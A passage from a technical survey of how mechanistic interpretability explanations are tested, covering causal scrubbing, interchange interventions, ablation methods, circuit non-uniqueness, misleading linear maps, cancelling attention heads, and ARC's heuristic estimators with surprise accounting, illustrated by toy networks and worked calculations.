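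The first row holds because scrubbing allows no swaps when all the information in every node matters under the interpretation, so the scrubbed network is just the original. The last row comes from the path tree, which can combine values from more inputs than swaps on the ordinary graph can. But this means the time to compute one scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, while an interchange intervention takes linear time.

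In practice, researchers compare only the outputs after an interchange intervention, so an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% doesn't guarantee that every variable in the algorithm corresponds to something in the network.

Early versions of the method had another gap, because they changed only one variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a network that runs five copies of the same check, whether x is between 5 and 10, and returns the majority verdict. In a false explanation of this network, two copies check only whether x is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is yes if at least four copies return yes. Replacing any one copy's value never exposes the error, but newer versions replace several at once and reject the explanation. Causal scrubbing also rejects it. When x is equally likely to be 1, 7 or 18, the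 network outputs yes a third of the time, but the scrubbed version does so only 23% of the time.

The third method in the comparison checks only whether each node's immediate result is right given its inputs, so small errors don't compound. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation is the same program with 32-bit numbers. After enough steps the two simulations reach completely different states, so the explanation fails under causal scrubbing and IIA. The local check finds only a small error at each step, which seems the more sensible result for many purposes.

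A test can be too strict for anomaly detection, which needs an explanation that fails on some unusual inputs. Jenner and colleagues note that such a test could force the explanation to include the mechanism that the detector is meant to flag.

### How the replacement value changes the score

The kind of ablation matters for a whole circuit, as it did for the single edge from A2 to B. The six-edge circuit gives 17 on input 3 under mean or resample ablation, but 11 under zero ablation.

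*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the current input, and only the damage from this deletion shows how important the component is. The replacement can also "spoof" later components by giving them false information, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of values the model has never processed.

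The paper proposes replacing the component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the a that minimises E[loss(N with the component set to a, N)]

The loss compares the ablated model's output with the full model's. There is usually no formula for a*, so the researchers approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than a*, because any such replacement amounts to drawing a constant at random, and each constant it might draw has an average loss at least as high as that of a*.

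Suppose we ablate A1 in the toy network with inputs 1 and 3 and measure the squared error in the output. The best constant is 4.25. The table compares the errors with results from GPT-2 small on the two-names task, where the paper ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from a second prompt with different names.

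| Ablation | Toy network: error after ablating A1 | GPT-2: optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | GPT-2: rank correlation with second-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 62.5 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 28.25 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 12.5 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 12.25 | 100% | 0.907 |

So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage from the standard methods is spoofing. The same holds for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits found with optimal ablation had 88% less divergence from the full model than those found with resampling, 62% less than with mean ablation, and 32% less than with a second prompt.

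The choice of ablation also affects how well the hand-made circuits compare with those found by search algorithms. With the other kinds of ablation, the algorithms found smaller circuits that diverged 84 to 85% less than the hand-made circuit on the two-names task, and 70 to 84% less on a task about years. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size were only 29% and 42% better. The paper presents this as evidence for optimal ablation, since people built the hand-made circuits from a detailed understanding of the model.

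Optimal ablation does less damage by definition, so the lower damage is not evidence that it is right. Its agreement with second-prompt patching is better evidence. Chan and colleagues argued against zero and mean ablation, and their argument applies to any constant. Suppose a model normally relies on module M2 but switches to a backup, M3, whenever M2 is inactive. Setting M2 to zero activates the backup, so M2 looks useless. Resampling M2 gives the model a plausible but wrong signal and does real damage. Optimal ablation would choose whichever constant best lets the backup take over. That correctly measures how well the model could do without M2, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the model is using M2 now.

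### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small hand-built graphs whose workings are known. In one case, the input is a list of numbers ending in +1 or −1, and the task is to add them up. The graph outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last number, so scrubbing swaps that number at random. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1 and the error drops to 0, a quarter of the time −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4, and otherwise it stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model does its task badly, because swaps then have more room to reduce the error.

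A hypothesis can also pass because it isn't specific enough. If one node of the interpretation stands for "sorts the list", scrubbing can't distinguish between different sorting algorithms. Splitting the node into the steps of one algorithm lets scrubbing test for that algorithm.

Chan and colleagues had themselves described several ways causal scrubbing can fail. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head gets the total right because the two omissions cancel. A hypothesis can also rewrite a noise term as the sum of two equal halves. Scrubbing then samples the halves separately, which cuts the variance of the noise in half and makes the model look better than it is.

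In the most extreme example, the hypothesis includes information that the model doesn't have. The model has to guess one bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. Half the rounds are easy, and in these a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and passes in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Under the hypothesis, however, the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm therefore replaces the input with one that has the same supposed answer. Half of these replacements are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that bit, so the scrubbed model answers correctly in half the hard rounds and passes in the rest. This raises its average to about 2.6.

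In all these cases, ignoring a correlation improves the score, so a hypothesis can score well while missing something that matters. Chan and colleagues address this by letting an adversary add to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the addition allow it. If any addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. In the induction head example, an adversary could add the inhibiting head, which would lower the predicted logit by 3.

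This wouldn't catch the mistake in the list example, because +1 replaces −1 as often as the reverse no matter how the adversary restricts the swaps, so the average error stays at 2. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested going further and picking the single worst swap that the hypothesis allows. Always swapping in +1 would raise the average error to 3 and expose the mistake.

A simpler fix is to compare losses input by input before averaging. In the list example, the loss changes by 1 on average, which reveals the mistake. Redwood's researchers have also started to look at individual losses. Another commenter defended comparing average losses, arguing that if the aim is to explain why a model does well overall, an explanation shouldn't be penalized for failing to reproduce random interference. The reply was that what looks like noise on one set of inputs could be a mechanism that determines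 the model's behavior on another. This reply seems stronger for anyone who wants an explanation to hold on new inputs.

One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing wrote in the same discussion that they should have presented it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but a successful prediction doesn't prove the hypothesis, because false hypotheses can make true predictions.

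In the adversarial version, the adversary may want to rewrite the network's graph in a way that can't be combined with the hypothesis's rewriting. Chan and colleagues call this "a pretty bad problem" because such rewriting is very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

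## Why a wrong or incomplete graph can pass the tests

Several contradictory explanations may all pass the same intervention tests. An explanation can also pass while leaving out parts whose effects cancel, and some tests are so lenient that passing them is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

### Several explanations can fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

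When every possible circuit was run as a network of its own, 85 made no errors. Reading a neuron as a logic gate means deciding which of its activations count as true and which as false. Those 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

In an even smaller network, one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. The network computes the XOR of a and b using the neurons h₁ = 1 + a − b and h₂ = 1 + b − a, and returns half the absolute difference between them.

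| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as true only when its value is 2, h₁ means "a and not b", h₂ means "b and not a", and the output is true when either neuron is true. If a value of 1 also counts as true, h₁ means "a or not b", h₂ means "b or not a", and the output is true unless both neurons are true. Both readings are correct for every input.

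Interventions can sometimes distinguish between such interpretations, so Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with the algorithms. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

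These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two circuits count as different even when they differ by a single harmless edge, and XOR has only four basic inputs on which an explanation can fail. Still, many of the explanations contradict each other about what the network computes.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. The other is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for all of the network's internal states and justifying anything it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since one with an extra node could still be right. The first response seems fine for predicting outputs on familiar inputs, but it works less well for anomaly detection, which depends on knowing which mechanism produced the output.

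In language models too, a graph can pass a test while omitting neurons that could produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that require two facts. In one, the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* to reach the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This happened mostly when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing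 some of the results.

The differences between circuits may not always matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the edges found for one group generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same group gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices of method instead of token frequency, and found circuits that were not interchangeable.

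### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Another problem with causal abstraction is the map that translates activations into new coordinates before a swap. Distributed alignment search trains this map by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every layer's activations still determine the input and that, for each possible output, some setting of those activations would produce it.

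For example, we can test the toy network against an algorithm with a variable F that is true if x is 3. The algorithm returns 17 if x is 3 or F is true, and 6 otherwise. No part of the network works this way. B and the output both depend on the sum of x, a1 and a2, which is 6 on input 1 and 12 on input 3, and an output of 17 requires a sum of 12. If we run the algorithm on either input with the value of F from the other, it returns 17. A non-linear map can make the network do the same by translating one swap into the activations (2, 7, 3) and the other into (4, 5, 3), which both add up to 12. IIA is then 100%, even though the network never produces these activations by itself. A linear map must change the sum by equal and opposite amounts in the two swaps, so it gets at most one of them right, and its IIA cannot exceed 75%.

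The experiments agree with the theorem and go beyond it. On the two-names task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The results for linear maps followed the model's ability more closely.

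Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the map:

- **Linearity.** This assumes that networks represent variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some small recurrent networks do have them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and limits how much its linear maps can amplify their input.
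- **Generalisation.** Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map for the two-names task failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a map that has memorised the answers.
- **Stricter structure.** *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives each variable its own separate set of low-level parts, changes several variables at once, and penalises maps that ignore causal influences. It says these measures reduce the problem without eliminating it.

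Requiring the map to be linear doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions. Suppose a network stores a number g, which is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman, and a number n, which makes the next verb plural if it is positive. For any single person, n is −1. The network never uses g to choose between "is" and "are", but one can build a linear map so that replacing g also changes n by the same amount. Replacing g in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman then raises both numbers by 2, so n becomes +1 and the verb becomes plural. This makes gender appear to control the verb, although only the map connects the two.

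The same researchers found what looks like a real case of this illusion in Llama-3.1 8B. When the model added two-digit numbers, a linear map seemed to locate the variable for carrying a one, because swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But ablating the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random directions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this isn't conclusive. The map was also slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, which had failed to locate the variable. However, the researchers prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

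### Parts that cancel

As the induction-head example showed, a graph can omit important parts when their effects cancel. To see which tests detect such an omission, suppose three attention heads contribute to a logit difference. H1 adds 3, H2 adds 2 and H3 subtracts 2. Ablating a head sets its contribution to zero.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | 3 |
| H1 | 3 |
| H1, H3 | 1 |
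| H1, H2 | 5 |
| H2, H3 | 0 |

H1 alone matches the full model, so the circuit containing only H1 is perfectly faithful. If we had kept the negative head, H3, we would have needed the positive head H2 to offset it. Because we left out H3, we don't notice that H2 is missing too.

The completeness test does not catch this omission. If we also ablate H1, the full model gives 2 − 2 = 0 and the circuit gives 0, so they still agree. The test would catch it if H3 worked only when H1 was active, because the full model without H1 would then give 2.

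The result also depends on the search method. A method that removes one head at a time, and keeps any head whose removal changes the score by more than 1, keeps all three. A method that searches for the smallest faithful set, as mask learning is meant to, drops H2 and H3 together. If it rewards a high score instead of one close to the model's, it keeps H1 and H2, and the resulting circuit scores higher than the full model. This may partly explain why some circuits on the MIB benchmark score several times higher than the full model.

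Real models have negative heads, which work against the right answer, though it isn't clear why training produces them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removed edges from the two-names circuit a few at a time and found that its faithfulness went up and down instead of steadily getting worse. They suggest that negative heads are one reason.

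Another problem is that backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose H1 adds 3, and a backup adds 3 only when H1 is inactive. Ablating either one alone then changes nothing. Yavuz notes that similar compensation happens between whole layers, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. A completeness test does catch a missing backup, because when H1 is removed from both, the full model still gives 3 while the circuit gives 0. An explanation should include the backup if we want to predict what happens when H1 fails, but not necessarily if we want to know how the model normally gets its answer.

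### Choosing arguments to get a result

A researcher could also mislead using only true statements from the table of heads. By choosing which heads' contributions to mention, they can argue for any of several scores from −2 to 5. ARC calls this cherry-picking. Heuristic explanations in general have this problem, because adding a valid argument can make an estimate worse. For example, H1 alone gives the correct score of 3, but adding H3's contribution lowers the estimate to 1.

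One remedy is to use an adversary, as in causal scrubbing. The researcher proposes head H1, which scores 3. The adversary adds H3, which lowers the score to 1. The researcher then adds H2, which raises the score back to 3, and the explanation now includes all the relevant heads. But ARC has found that such exchanges do not always settle on an answer. If the network has a finite number of parts, the exchange must eventually end, but perhaps only when the explanation includes the whole network. If two learned models play the two sides, training them against each other may also be unstable.

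Another remedy is to compare the explanation's score with the best score that positive parts can reach by themselves. In the example, H1 and H2 together reach 5. H1 alone reaches 60% of that, so a search that requires 90% must include H2. This method doesn't need an adversary, and it may work well where the full model scores much lower than its positive parts would.

However, the second remedy assumes that contributions roughly add up. Yavuz's results partly support this for small groups of neurons. Adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets, although subsets had only about 80% of the effect that the sum predicted. The assumption fails for backup heads. If H1 and its backup can each supply 3, but never both at once, H1 alone reaches the best positive score of 3. A head that adds 2 on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the rest is also hard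 to classify, because its average effect is zero. Because the method deliberately leaves out negative parts, its explanation predicts a score of 5 when the model gives 3. The method is better suited to finding omitted positive parts than to estimating the model's behaviour.

### How published circuits did on statistical tests

Early papers on circuits often reported a faithfulness score without a standard for judging whether it was good. Shi and colleagues proposed three tests:

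- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two circuits written into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The docstring circuit in the table predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, and the later-year circuit completes date ranges.

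| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only two from GPT-2 small; the others came from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the two-names circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

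A circuit passes the first two tests if they fail to find a difference, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

Comparisons with random circuits are easier to pass. The two-names and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, but even a random circuit that large is probably missing some edges that the task needs. Measuring the damage from removing a circuit can also mislead. When removed edges carried values from a second prompt, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the whole model.

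Some evaluations also make the test too easy by keeping every edge that leaves a node in the circuit, even edges that the search rejected. In the toy network, a circuit that includes the edge from A1 to B would also get the edge from A1 to the output. Makou and colleagues later found that these extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

Yavuz also found that comparing chosen neurons with random ones, a popular control, can be too weak a test. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like A2 in the toy network, each of these neurons had nearly the same value on every input.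 The model's preference for the right answer depended on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

### Planted circuits and guarantees

A more direct check is to use networks whose circuits are known in advance. Tan and colleagues describe how the benchmark InterpBench makes them. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The compiled weights look very different from those of a trained model, so a new transformer is trained to have the same circuit with more natural weights. The training swaps activations between inputs and requires the new model to respond as the program would.

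This gives researchers known answers to check against, but for easier cases than the ones they care about. Both of the hand-written circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr. This shows that good circuits of this kind can pass, but not how often a bad circuit would pass in a network with backups and negative heads. InterpBench also had too few distinct cases for Tan and colleagues, who had to add more.

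Researchers can also check a negative result by planting a difference and testing whether their method detects it. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules. Depending on a cue, a model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in those six. This makes it less likely that the method missed a real difference when it found none between rare and common tokens.

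Most tests sample a limited number of inputs and replacement values, so a circuit could pass and still fail on one that nobody tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses neural network verification tools to prove that a circuit stays faithful for every input in a continuous region, or for every replacement value in a continuous range. It reports much stronger guarantees than sampling gives.

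The method can also guarantee several kinds of minimality with the help of monotonicity, the property that a faithful circuit stays faithful when we add parts to it. If monotonicity holds and removing any single part makes a circuit unfaithful, then no smaller circuit inside it can be faithful. A faithful smaller circuit would stay faithful as we added parts back until only one was missing, which contradicts the assumption. Monotonicity fails for the three heads from earlier, because H1 alone is faithful but adding H3 lowers the score from 3 to 1. Removing any one of the three heads also makes the circuit unfaithful, so the full set looks minimal even though H1 would be enough.

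A successful proof of this kind rules out unlucky sampling for the region and kind of ablation it covers. Another circuit could still have the same guarantee, and the proof doesn't establish what the circuit's parts compute.

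## Estimating behaviour from the graph by assuming independence

A proof about a network has to cover every way its parts could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Suppose 100 small effects each add 1 to an output or subtract 1 from it, with no discernible pattern. A proof has to allow for any total from −100 to 100. Treating the effects as independent coin flips gives an estimate of 0, with a typical error of about 10. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that provable guarantees will not work for large networks because proofs are too strict in this way. ARC wants to estimate behaviour by assuming independence instead, and to revise the estimate whenever someone points out a pattern.

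Circuit research already relies on such guesses. A researcher who finds that one curve-detecting neuron in an image model feeds another usually assumes, without proof, that no third neuron cancels the signal.

### Heuristic estimators

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at Y, written G(Y | Π). It resembles a proof checker, but it always returns a number, even when it hasn't received the valid proof that a proof checker would need to give a verdict.

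*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 · 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 · 4.5 = 90.5. After a proof for each of the twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

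If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the presumption of independence also gives a default estimate for their product, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is an average. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by two. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by one, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Taking this into account overturns the estimate. For primes that differ by two, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

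Random sampling also fits the definition, since it produces a best guess. But it would give the same answer if someone scrambled the network's workings without changing its outputs, so it does not show why the network behaves as it does. ARC is looking for estimators that work forward from the structure of the computation.

### Propagating means and covariances

The simplest estimators work on arithmetic circuits, which are graphs whose nodes add or multiply. Mean propagation goes through the nodes in order and estimates each one's average. It adds the averages of the inputs at a sum node, which is always exact, and multiplies them at a product node, which is exact only if the two factors are uncorrelated.

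Suppose X is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the circuit computes X · X. Mean propagation gives 0 · 0 = 0, as if the two copies of X were separate random draws. The true average is 1. Covariance propagation gets this right because it also tracks how nodes vary together:

E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B)

The covariance of X with itself is its variance, 1, so the estimate is 0 · 0 + 1 = 1. Covariance propagation also corrects the estimate when two different factors depend on the same variable. If Z is a standard normal variable independent of X, mean propagation estimates the average of (X + Z)(1 + Z) as 0 · 1 = 0. The factors have a covariance of 1 because both contain Z, so covariance propagation gives the true average, 0 + 1 = 1.

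To continue past a product P = AB, the estimator also needs P's variance and its covariance with every other node C. These depend on more than the covariances of A, B and C, so covariance propagation assumes that all the values are jointly Gaussian. Writing μ for means and σ for covariances, this gives

Cov(P, C) = σ_AC μ_B + σ_BC μ_A

Var(P) = σ_AB² + 2σ_AB μ_A μ_B + σ_AA σ_BB + σ_AA μ_B² + σ_BB μ_A²

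Christiano and colleagues choose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with the given covariances, so choosing it adds as few other assumptions as possible. It can still fit poorly. If we square X three times, covariance propagation gives X² a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, X⁴ a mean of 1 + 2 = 3 and a variance of 16, and X⁸ a mean of 9 + 16 = 25. The first two means are right, but the true mean of X⁸ is 105. The Gaussian assumption fails because X² is never negative and is occasionally very large.

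### Cumulants

Cumulants correct for such departures from a Gaussian. The cumulant of a group of quantities, written κ, is the part of their average product that smaller groups do not account for. For one quantity it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three, it is whatever makes this equation true:

E[ABC] = κ(A, B, C) + Cov(A, B)E[C] + Cov(A, C)E[B] + Cov(B, C)E[A] + E[A]E[B]E[C]

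For jointly Gaussian variables, all cumulants beyond the covariance are zero. Cumulant propagation tracks some higher-order cumulants and sets the rest to zero. This generalises the presumption of independence, because it assumes that a group of variables has no interaction beyond those of its smaller subgroups unless there is an argument to the contrary.

Let Y = X². Its first four cumulants with itself are 1, 2, 8 and 48, and the average of Y⁴, which is X⁸, is

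κ₁⁴ + 6κ₁²κ₂ + 3κ₂² + 4κ₁κ₃ + κ₄

The table shows the result if we know some of these cumulants exactly and set the others to zero.

| Cumulants of Y kept | Estimated average of X⁸ |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Mean and variance | 25 |
| First three | 57 |
| First four | 105 |

### A ReLU layer

In a neural network, the linear steps are easy. If a layer's inputs have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ exactly. The ReLU that follows needs an approximation. If its input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

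μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. For a standard normal input this is 0.40, whereas applying the ReLU to the mean gives 0. A ReLU also shrinks covariances. If its input and another quantity are jointly Gaussian, their covariance after the ReLU is the original one times Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the input is positive.

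In the toy network with inputs 1 and 3, B applies a ReLU to x + a1 + a2 − 7, whose mean is 2. The variances of x, a1 and a2 are 1, 4 and 0, and the covariance of x and a1 is 2. The estimate of the network's average output improves as we use more of this information.

| Information used | Standard deviation of B's input | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 11 |
| Means and variances | 2.24 | 11.23 |
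| Means, variances and covariance | 3 | 11.45 |
| Exact calculation | 3 | 11.5 |

The last 0.05 of error arises because B's input takes only two values, which a bell curve describes poorly.

### Arguments as lists of what to track

Tracking the covariance of every pair of nodes takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and tracking higher cumulants takes much longer. An argument can therefore be a list of the pairs or larger groups that matter, with every other cumulant set to zero. A good argument for the toy network would include the pair x and a1.

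Leaving pairs out can produce impossible estimates. Suppose A, B and C each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the argument lists a covariance of 0.9 between A and B and another of 0.9 between B and C. If we set the covariance of A and C to zero, the estimated average of (A − 2B + C)² is

6 − 4 · 0.9 − 4 · 0.9 + 2 · 0 = −1.2

The average of a square cannot be negative. The maximum-entropy guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues do not know how to make such a guess for higher cumulants without exponentially more computing time. They also reject rounding negative estimates up to zero, because this discards everything that went into the estimate.

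### Surprise accounting

An explanation with enough arguments can predict a behaviour perfectly just by repeating the whole computation. ARC therefore scores explanations by their total surprise, in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of an explanation is the number of times something in it had to turn out a particular way for no apparent reason. The surprise of the behaviour given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks. An outcome with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits.

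ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven gates into one value, and a final gate combines the two values. The gates look random, but the output is True for all 256 possible input combinations.

With no explanation, each output could equally well have been False, so each contributes 1 bit and the total is 256. Three arguments reduce it:

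1. **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR of two random values is True three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 · log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.
2. **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** There are 15 pairs of corresponding gate inputs in the two halves. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one member of the pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits. Corresponding values therefore start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are still random, the correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of True to 0.78125.
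3. **Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other.** This costs 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it makes one half the exact negation of the other. A value or its negation is always True, so nothing remains to explain.

| Argument added | Bits it costs | Bits it saves | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 149.75 | 107.25 |
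| Pattern of NOT gates | 15 | 15.08 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 7 | 91.17 | 23 |

The benefit of including the pattern of NOT gates barely exceeds the penalty for adding it, but the last argument would have no benefit without it. A search that rejected any argument with such a small net benefit would miss the best explanation.

Of these explanations, only the 23-bit one is a proof. Checking all 256 inputs would also be a proof, but each check would succeed for no apparent reason, so the total would still be 256 bits. Similarly, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

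The minimum here is probably 23 bits, because ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random, negating a copy of it, and joining the two with an OR. For neural networks, ARC hopes to write an explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimise its total surprise while the network trains.

### What an argument should cost

Counting choices is easy in a circuit with a few gates. For a network with continuous activations, there are at least three ways to measure an argument's complexity.

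Description length is the number of bits needed to write the argument down. If an argument is a list of covariances to track, a simple version is the number of covariances in the list.

Information gain measures how much the argument changes the expected distribution of the network's internal values. It is the average of log₂(p/q) over real activations, where q is the default distribution and p is the distribution given the argument. In the Boolean circuit, this agrees with description length. For example, the probability that the final gate is an OR rises from ½ to 1, which is a gain of 1 bit. But the two measures differ for covariances. Suppose two Gaussian values have a correlation of 0.9 and two others have a correlation of 0.1. The description length is the same for tracking either pair, while the information gain is 1.2 bits for the strong correlation and 0.007 bits for the weak one.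 It is unclear which measure is better, or how the two are related in general.

Compute is the amount of work the estimator does when it uses the argument, and each extra covariance adds terms to the calculation. Measuring compute also lets us compare different kinds of estimator. For example, propagating a distribution through n layers takes roughly n steps, while running N samples takes roughly n · N.

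Description length and information gain are easy to game because they don't count what is already in the estimator. An estimator could have a single switch, where "off" means guessing at random and "on" means measuring the circuit's output on every input. Turning the switch on takes 1 bit and explains everything, so the total falls from 256 bits to 1. ARC's own accounting also omits the circuit's wiring, which the estimator is given and uses to work out how correlations pass through the circuit. Counting computation would penalise the estimator with the switch, because it has to measure every output, but not one that already has the answer stored inside it.

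The surprise that remains after an explanation is also hard to define for networks. For ARC's circuit, a researcher can add up the surprise over all 256 inputs. A network with continuous inputs has infinitely many, so the researcher has to decide how many samples to count.

### Grouping paths that share an input

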